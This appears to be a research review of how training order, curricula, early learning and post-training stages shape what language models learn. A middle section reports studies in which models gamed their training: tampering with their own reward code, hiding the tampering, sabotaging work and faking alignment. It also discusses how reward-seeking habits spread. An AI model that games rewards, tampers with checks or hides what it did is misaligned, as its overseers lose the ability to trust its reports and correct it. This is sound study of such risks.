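The report set the learning constant using a single run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, higher than for a forecast based only on the starting model's best result in many attempts. The predictions left more than a third of the variation unexplained. The result is still useful evidence that SFT affects later reinforcement learning through the behaviours it makes common, and that much of this effect can be measured in advance.

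*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight language models and seven algorithms, the single largest component of the parameter changes accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. That component moved in nearly a straight line throughout training. Extrapolating from an early stretch sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance.

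Straight-line forecasts fail when learning comes in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends a theory of neural network learning to predict that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. A straight-line forecast made during a flat stretch would have missed the next drop in regret, and one made just before the sudden success on the factory puzzles would have missed that success.

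### Habits that work across many tasks

A behaviour's advantage can disappear during training. Suppose answers that use some general habit score 0.9 on average while the rest score 0.5. The habit spreads as long as that gap lasts. If the model also learns task-specific tricks that raise its other answers to 0.9, the reward no longer favours the habit, and if the habit is still rare, it stays rare. It could have become dominant if it had started out more common or if the tricks had been harder to learn.

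*Physics of RL* studies this race in a toy model where training runs until nothing more changes. Its main example is a habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward. The habit's final frequency depends on how often the model reasons that way at first, how much doing so helps, and how quickly the model improves with and without it. So in this toy model, the order of learning affects the end point even with unlimited training.

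The number of training tasks also affects what is learned first. If each task supplies 100 updates, a trick that works on only one task gets 100 updates however many tasks there are, while a habit that carries over fully gets 10,000 across 100 tasks. In the toy model, such a habit is learned first once the variety of tasks passes a threshold, which is higher for habits that were rarer at the start. The pattern also held in simulations where the tasks differed, provided that the habit helped on average and carried over at least as well as the direct skills.

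The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that learning a task-specific skill doesn't improve the attempts that reason about reward. It proposes testing the idea on specially trained language models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Discussion of why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and the team wants measurements that researchers can use to compare and test them. Knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common would also help developers address the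 cause. The team reports that experiments on language models, across different reinforcement learning pipelines, support the framework.

Researchers have tried to measure reward-seeking, the main example in *Physics of RL*, during real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looks for a rise in it over a training run of OpenAI's o3. By the toy model's logic, careful checking or honest reporting could also spread if it raised scores across enough tasks. Developers broaden the mix of tasks mainly to make models more capable, but if the toy model is right about variety, this also changes which habits training selects, even if the scoring of each task stays the same.

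## Training on tasks from easy to hard

If the tasks a model learns first affect what it can learn from later, developers can try to choose a good order. Researchers call such an order a curriculum, and it usually runs from easy to hard. A curriculum might only help a model reach the same result sooner, or it might lead to a different result.

### Squares before rectangles

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) argued in *Curriculum Learning* that starting with easy examples can affect both how fast a model learns and which solution it reaches. Learning should be faster because the model wastes less time on examples it isn't ready for. Where training could settle at many local optima, this order might also steer it towards a better one.

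Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. In the curriculum version, it trained only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles at first, then switched to shapes of all proportions. Training lasted for up to 256 passes through the data, and switching after 128 gave the lowest error. Because the curriculum included more examples overall, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it still did significantly worse than the curriculum network. This is decent early evidence that order matters, although the mixed network was also trained in its final passes on a different blend of images from the test.

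Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, ran a much larger test, with more than 25,000 image classifiers on four datasets. They ranked images by how reliably networks that had not trained on them classified them correctly. Training then began with part of the dataset and gradually added the rest, easiest first, hardest first, or in random order. On the two main datasets, they tried 180 schedules for adding images, each with all three orders and three random seeds, and compared them with 540 ordinary training runs.

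With a normal amount of training, no order gave a statistically significant advantage. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but so did the best ordinary runs, as one would expect when selecting the best of hundreds of attempts. The hardest-first schedule made networks learn difficult images sooner, so they took a different path to much the same accuracy.

Putting easy images first helped in two situations. It improved accuracy when Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and the gain was larger with 352 steps. Putting hard images first didn't help. Easy-first training also did much better when 20% to 80% of the images had scrambled labels, but at two of these noise levels the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so that gain came from leaving out bad data and had little to do with order.

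*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of data selection from the effect of data order in language model pretraining. It took three curricula whose performance peaked partway through training and then fell, and trained new models on the same data up to the peak, but in shuffled order. These models beat ordinary random training, so the selection of data helped, and the ordered versions did better still. However, the comparison stops at the point where each curriculum was doing best, which favours the curriculum.

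### Easy tasks that unlock hard ones

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn nothing from a task it never solves, so whether it learns the task at all can depend on the curriculum. Supervised training differs because even a very hard example comes with a right answer to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a route-finding puzzle. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped network and must give the path from the centre to a named tip. The hard version has ten branches with ten points each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never solved it. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the success rate at zero, and so did three methods designed for tasks with rare rewards. Two of those methods give credit for individual steps that raise the chance of success, but when every continuation fails,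 every step gets the same score.

The model learned to solve the hard puzzles when half of its training puzzles were smaller, with five branches of five points. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same. With this mixture, the model solved about 85% of the hard puzzles, while a model trained only on the smaller puzzles solved about 65%.

Some easy puzzles didn't help. When the mixture included stars with only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then answered, even on stars with ten. When the branches were very short, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. But a mixture of all four kinds worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

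Prakash and Buvanesh set no order for the puzzles, and the model earned its first rewards on the smaller ones because it could solve some of them. But their results suggest what a strict order would do. If all the hard puzzles came first, the model would barely change during that stage, then learn only from the smaller ones and finish at around 65%. If the smaller puzzles came first, the model would get plenty of signal from the hard ones later. The two models would end with different abilities despite training on the same puzzles with the same reward. The gap should close, though, if the model that started with the hard puzzles trained on them again.

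Choosing useful tasks can matter much more than sorting them. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trained agents on sequences of six environments. With a carefully generated curriculum, the agents always succeeded at the final task. With 30 random sequences, the success rate was 10% after short training and 63% after longer training. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised the short-training rate only to 13%.

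### Difficulty curricula for reasoning models

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, ran one of the more careful tests of easy-to-hard training in language models. They generated arithmetic and logic problems with a known number of reasoning steps, which avoids the risk that the problems had appeared in the pretraining data. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones. They compared five schedules, including hard-first and random order, using the same number of updates for each.

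The table shows accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems for three of the models, before and after training with GRPO. "Chains" are problems in which each step builds on the last. Training covered chains of up to five steps and sums of up to ten quantities.

| Model | Test problems | Before training | Random order | Easy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
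| Llama 3.2 3B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 51% | 59% | 58% |

The other schedules gave similar results, as did SFT and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Order also made little difference to answer length.

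This fits with the star puzzles. Before training, the smallest Llama model already solved 59% of the easiest sums and 4% of the hardest in its training range, so random order gave it something to learn from at the start, as the mixture of small and large stars did. Easy-first training would help more if a random batch almost never contained a solvable problem. Mordig and colleagues didn't measure how quickly each schedule reached its final accuracy, and they tested only fixed schedules, so an adaptive curriculum might do better.

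Several papers report gains from ordering tasks by difficulty. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), models trained in random order learned quickly at first but levelled off below those trained from easy to hard, while models trained from hard to easy did worst throughout. A curriculum that adapted to the model's progress did best. *AdaCuRL* (2025) also found that an adaptive curriculum beat shuffled data. Neither adaptive result isolates the effect of order, because an adaptive curriculum also changes how often the model sees each problem. *AdaCuRL* also adjusts the reference policy during training, which changes the objective.

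*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) challenges the null result more directly, because it held the data, objective and training budget fixed. Using three open models and five measures of difficulty, it found that order alone could substantially change mathematical reasoning. But whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy worked better depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. That may reflect real interactions between these factors, but with so many combinations some orders will do best by chance, as the best schedules did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The finding is also of little practical use to a developer who doesn't know which direction to choose.

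### Whether more training closes the gap

To tell a faster route from a better destination, researchers need training runs long enough to show where each recipe levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solves to a curve:

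pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the pass rate near the start, C is the computing time used so far, and A is the curve's ceiling. C_mid is the computing time needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A curriculum that only saves time changes C_mid or B, while one that improves the final pass rate raises A.

Suppose two recipes start at 20% and have the same ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1. One reaches half of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours and the other after 4,000. The first is clearly ahead after 4,000 hours, at about 47% to 40%, but the gap is less than one point after 100,000 hours.

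Khatri and colleagues concluded that curricula mainly affect efficiency and barely move the performance ceiling. But in one of their comparisons, the estimated ceiling rose when they permanently dropped any prompt that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. This benefit may depend on the rest of the recipe, because when they removed components from their finished recipe one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Dropping mastered prompts also changes which tasks the objective includes.

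The ceilings are partly extrapolated, and estimates from three runs of the same recipe varied by about two percentage points. Models with the same pass-rate ceiling could also still behave differently in other ways.

### Mathematics before science

Order seems to matter more when the stages cover different subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of several subjects. After mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% on a mathematics test and 40.8% on a science test. In the opposite order it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. With three subjects, the gap between the best and worst orders was larger:

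| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Forgetting explains part of this. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but 25.4% after further training on mathematics. But forgetting can't explain why the model did worse at logic when logic came last, or worse at mathematics when mathematics followed science. In those cases, the earlier stage seems to have made the later subject harder to learn. The science questions were all multiple choice, which may have encouraged habits that don't suit the other subjects, though Yang and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

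This is much better evidence of path dependence than most curriculum studies provide, because both orders used the same problems. But it comes from one fairly small model, and briefly training that model further on all the subjects might remove much of the difference between the two orders. Mixing the subjects avoided the worst losses and gave the best results in science and logic.

*Omni-Thinker* (2025) instead favours training on subjects in sequence. It measures how training on each subject affects performance on the others and uses the results to predict a good order. The predicted best order was code, mathematics, general questions and then creative writing, and the predicted worst was the reverse. On general questions, the chosen order scored 52.2%, against 48.8% for mixed training and 49.8% for merging separately trained models. A well-chosen order can evidently beat mixed training,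 but the gain is small compared with what Yang and colleagues' model lost from a bad order.

Developers also order subjects so that one stage prepares the model for the next. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with RLHF on general prompts, then trains the model on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. According to the paper, RLHF makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for useful reasoning within a length limit. Here, human feedback on general answers helps the model learn from later rewards that involve no human judgement.

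### From flattery to tampering

A curriculum could also teach unwanted behaviour. Practice at mild cheating might make a model more likely to attempt serious cheating. Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* on a series of artificial tasks whose scoring the model could exploit.

The first stage rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's political views, and the next rewarded flattery in a task that involved using tools. Later stages rewarded it for falsifying a checklist that recorded whether it had done its work. The researchers then tested whether the model would tamper with the code that calculated its own reward, a worse behaviour that it had not been trained on.

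After the full curriculum, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also tried to hide the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, that many trials would produce about 137 cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Training on the early stages also made the model more likely to game later tasks before it had trained on them.

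Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to game the early tasks. This made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the curriculum didn't prevent tampering either. So correcting the visible behaviour removed only part of what the model had learned from it. What remained matters more for alignment than a few points on a mathematics test, and it resembles the hidden differences that Lu and colleagues found between models that refused harmful requests equally often.

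The experiment has serious limits as evidence about real training because tampering was rare, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers deliberately rewarded misbehaviour at every stage. A developer who noticed flattery early would presumably try to stop rewarding it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can carry gaming over to a more serious task without any reward for that task.

The experiment doesn't show that the order of the tasks caused the tampering. A model that had completed more stages had also received more reward for gaming, and for more kinds of gaming. The same tasks in random order might have produced just as much tampering, or more.

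Later work suggests that a graded series isn't necessary. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage work and to pretend to be aligned, although it hadn't first been trained on easier forms of gaming, such as flattery. A graded series might still make such generalisation more likely or more serious, but there doesn't seem to be a published study that varies the order of the same gaming tasks while holding total exposure fixed.

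Such a study would be hard to design. If the most serious tasks came first, the model might never try to game them and so never be rewarded for doing so. It would then have seen the same tasks as a model that started with flattery, but with much less practice at being rewarded for cheating. Researchers could avoid this by training both models on the same fixed set of example answers in opposite orders. That would equalise their exposure, but it would also remove the exploration through which one stage of reinforcement learning leads to the next. A fuller test would include both the reinforcement learning version and the fixed-answer version, each followed by a long stage of training that is the same for both models.

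## How early learning constrains later learning in neural networks

The order of training has a lasting effect only if later training fails to undo what earlier training did. Later training could fail to do so because a feature the network learned first makes another unnecessary, because early updates commit the network to one kind of solution, or because the network gets worse at learning. Much of the evidence comes from work on image classifiers and simulated robots between 2017 and 2024, but researchers have recently run similar tests on language models.

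How much training runs differ is separate from how early they diverge. If the last few thousand examples cause the differences, checking a model halfway through training will reveal little about the finished model. If every run reaches the same solution early, a halfway check will be reliable, but changing the order of the training examples won't affect the result. The idea that a model could acquire a goal early and keep it requires runs to diverge early and stay different.

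### When one feature makes another unnecessary

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A simple network scores each photograph by adding w₁ for a cow's shape and w₂ for grass, and the correct score is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes the weights of the visible features in proportion to the remaining error. If the early photographs hide the background, w₁ rises to 1. By the time grass appears, the error is zero, so w₂ stays at 0. If the early photographs hide the cow instead, w₂ rises to 1 and w₁ stays at 0. Both networks score the full photographs perfectly, but the first gives a cow on a beach a score of 1 and the second gives it 0.

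A deeper network can preserve a feature's early lead because the feature's influence is the product of several weights. Suppose each feature has two equal weights, so that shape starts with a strength of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and grass with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the other weight in its pair, so shape grows faster. If the steps are small, shape stays 100 times as strong as grass, and the two end at about 0.99 and 0.01. If each feature had only one weight, starting at the same strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001, both would grow by the same amount and end at about 0.505 and 0.495.

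*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) studies competition between two input pathways, comparable to those from two eyes. A temporary fault in one pathway did the most harm early in learning, and it did more harm in deeper networks.

Competition between features determines what a network learns only when the training data can be fit in more than one way. If one in twenty cows in the training images stands on sand, a network that relies on grass to identify cows will make some errors, and enough training should correct them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment data can often be fit in more than one way.

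The theory they draw on also gives a reason to expect less path dependence. In Bayesian inference, each type of solution has a penalty of roughly:

n × average loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. If a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one but a λ that is 50 lower, the formula favours the simple one up to about 55,000 examples and the complex one after that. The order of the examples doesn't appear in the formula, and the early preference for the simple solution is temporary. However, gradient training doesn't necessarily find the solutions that this theory favours.

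### Early commitment to one region

Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which each point is a setting of the network's weights and height is the loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how early an image classifier commits to one valley. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training both on the same data, but with different shuffling and different random alterations to the images. Then they blended the two sets of final weights:

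W = α W₁ + (1 − α) W₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one network to the other. Frankle and colleagues counted the networks as in the same region if the error along the line rose by less than two percentage points, a property called linear mode connectivity.

When the copies separated at the very start of training, blends of them did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest type of network. Copies of a ResNet-20 ended in the same region if they shared the first 3% of training. The figure was 1.5% for a VGG-16 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. The result held for the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 even when each copy got a full training run after the split, so it wasn't caused by the copies having less time to drift apart. Because the copies had the same starting weights, the experiment also separates the effect of shuffling and image alterations from the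 effect of initialisation.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers settle into a region early in training. We can infer less from it about their behaviour, because networks in different regions can be equally good. The ResNet-20s' accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between starting weights.

### Similar scores from different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found much larger differences between models by testing them on unfamiliar examples. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained model and training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

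On a familiar test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. A second test used sentence pairs for which shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will accept the inference. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the second test's six broad categories, so the training data had left only some of their behaviour undetermined.

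Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of these same models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They found no barrier between models that relied on shared words, or between models that handled word order better, but they did find one between the two groups. In this case, the region of the landscape did correspond to the rule a model had learned.

They also followed models through training on a related task, spotting duplicate questions. Some shortcut models near the boundary between the two groups drifted towards the group that generalised better, while models deep inside either group became more firmly separated. This suggests that more of the same training wouldn't have corrected all the shortcuts, and that a check partway through might have revealed some of them.

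### Fifty stable pretraining runs

Pretraining looks more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) examined 50 training runs of the Pythia language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, final accuracy was similar across seeds, and linguistic knowledge developed at about the same points in training. The only clear outliers were two runs at the largest size, both of which had spikes in their loss.

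The models agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at around 0.5 between seeds. At that level, two models would choose the same answer about 63% of the time on questions with four equally common options. Models this small guess at many questions, so some of the disagreement is probably noise rather than evidence that the models learned different rules.

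The choice of test questions can also exaggerate the differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected differences between the trained models.

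The Pythia runs offer mixed evidence on checking a model halfway through training. Statistics of the weights showed that the two bad runs had departed from the normal pattern long before their performance suffered. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from those statistics.

### Separating the starting weights from the order

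A random seed usually sets both a network's starting weights and the order of its data, so most seed studies can't separate their effects. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did so by training BERT with every combination of a set of starting weights for the final classifier and a set of data orders. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that work on BERT has found that both contribute to the variation in results. Its own experiments on image classifiers suggest that the lasting influence of the starting weights depends on the training recipe.

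*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes a larger test on an artificial problem. The researchers pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving them the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate a type of angle, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on groups that mixed the two.

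The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would do well, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. Changing the data order during fine-tuning usually had a much smaller effect than changing the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park also paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights or its data order did in the new pairings. The good results came from particular combinations of the two, so a developer couldn't expect one good order to work from every starting point.

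A further experiment tested whether learning information late can have the same effect as learning it early. Models that saw no statement connecting the Americas to the rest of the world during pretraining formed two separate internal maps. Later training on the missing connections didn't merge the maps, and none of 25 fine-tuning runs exceeded an accuracy of about 20% on mixed groups. Only about 22% of the ordinary models exceeded that level, so the contrast is weaker than it first appears. Training a model with two maps to copy the internal representations of a model with one map did raise its accuracy, but training it to copy that model's outputs didn't.

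Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters to measure what two models still share from their histories. In subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers some animal writes number sequences, and a student model trained on them acquires the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control model, and the typical increase among those students.

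| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing the starting weights mattered more than sharing the data order, but changing the order alone still weakened the transfer considerably. This ranking may not hold for other models, since in a similar comparison of OLMo models, sharing the training corpus helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. These experiments measure how compatible two models are internally, not how differently they behave.

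### Early damage that more training doesn't repair

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether neural networks have critical periods like those in animals, when poor vision early in life causes permanent damage. They trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times as high.

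Those networks had extra training on bad data, so that result alone doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The researchers also blurred the images for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur began around the 30th pass, and late blur did little or no harm. If networks retained best what they learned last, late blur should have done the most harm. The swapped-order result from Lu and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, with safety text helping only when it came last.

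The effect depended on what the network learned from the early data. Turning the pictures upside down or scrambling their labels had no lasting effect once normal training resumed. Pure noise did less harm than blur, probably because the network learned from blurred pictures to ignore fine detail. The damage seems to come from learning the wrong basic features, since networks recovered well from mistakes in how they used features.

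Early training can make a network less accurate even when nothing is wrong with the data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training data as well as networks trained on the full dataset from the start, but they did worse on new images. With one common optimiser, an 18-layer network trained on the full dataset from the start reached 78.0% accuracy on one dataset and 41.4% on another, compared with 74.4% and 35.0% when it was trained on half the data first. On an easier dataset of house numbers, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy (93.6% and 93.5%).

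Logistic regression, a simpler method whose loss has no separate minima, was little affected. Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap for the 18-layer network, but training then took about as long as starting again, apparently because those settings erased most of what the network had learned in the first stage. A quicker remedy was to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little noise before the second stage. The effect of the first stage could therefore be removed, but not by ordinary training with the original settings.

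Reinforcement learning can make damage from early training worse, because a poor policy also collects poor data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot. After the robot had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points, then resumed normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

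In a second experiment, a fresh network trained on the data that a failing robot had collected soon approached the best possible performance, so bad data wasn't the main problem. Resetting some or all of a network's layers at intervals, while keeping the stored data, raised a standard algorithm's typical score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. These algorithms train repeatedly on old data, which gives the earliest experience the most influence. GRPO normally uses fresh answers, so it should be less exposed to this form of the problem.

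### Losing the capacity to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

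They also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have often used for RLHF. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the task never changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed every attempt. Penalising large weights reduced the problem, and regularly resetting a few little-used units worked better.

Language models lose plasticity much more gently. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens at each turn. At intervals they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Practice in other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The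 number of turns before this decline was roughly:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. By this formula, a model twice the size can train on about 77% more tokens before the decline begins. The decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Those figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested, and the changes in learning speed were small. Three small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt switches between languages weren't the only cause.

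Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model's performance more sensitive to any change in its parameters. The model can still change, but fine-tuning does more damage to what it already knows.

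Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models improve more during fine-tuning when developers pretrain them with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Some models that were worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning, so pretraining loss did not reliably predict how well a model would learn later, as with Yang and Park's transformers.

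### Traces that fade and traces that last

Other evidence suggests that language models go through similar stages even when they are trained on different data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with the frequencies of short and long sequences of words. As training continues, the predictions match the frequencies of longer sequences more closely and those of shorter ones less closely, so some of the earliest patterns in the models' predictions weaken.

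*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on data in random order and in three curricula based on linguistic measures. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, but the curricula changed how long each phase lasted. Differences in training stability shrank in larger models. The phases describe broad patterns in training, though, so they could miss differences like the ones McCoy and colleagues found.

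*Commutator Memory* explains why swapping two small updates has only a slight effect. For one step on source A and one on source B, the difference between the two orders is approximately:

η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here η is the step size, g is the gradient from each source, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first step changes the gradient from the second source. Because η is squared, halving the step size cuts the difference to a quarter but only halves the updates. Across four language models, this pattern in the weights identified the order of training in 92% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, but the pattern faded with further training.

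Some traces of early learning last much longer, even when performance converges. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted from abroad. One model, trained first on German, lost almost all its ability to recognise German within 4,000 updates on French. It eventually reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

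The lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, still showed signs of the first language, and those signs stopped fading during the rest of training. When the researchers reintroduced the lost language, models with early exposure relearned it 14% faster than models that had never encountered it, and also faster than models whose first language was related to it. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without that early exposure removed a significant part of the advantage.

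## Changing the order of post-training stages

Developers nearly always begin post-training with SFT and train on preferences or rewards afterwards. In practice, each stage stops well before it finds the best available policy. If every stage did find it, SFT would overwrite earlier training on the prompts it covers, and two reward stages would give the same result in either order. A few experiments have examined how the stages affect a model's values, here meaning the positions it takes on contested questions and the requests it refuses.

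### SFT sets a model's stances early

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked how four models' answers to contested questions changed during post-training. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The questions came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The researchers removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

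They compared two popular sets of SFT examples, neither of which was made to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability was within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15.

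The models seem to have picked up the slant of their examples. Among the examples related to the test topics, about 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

The researchers then trained these models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but has no reference policy. They conclude that this changed the models' stances little or not at all, but their results were more mixed. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer rose by between 1 and 27 points, depending on the algorithm and the topic. The largest rise, for SimPO on climate change, was bigger than the rise Alpaca had produced on immigration. A fairer summary is that SFT could move stances a long way very quickly, and that standard preference training usually moved them less.

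### Preference pairs that express the same values

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data. In both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. A comparison between two neutral answers about immigration, for example, does not train a model to be less neutral.

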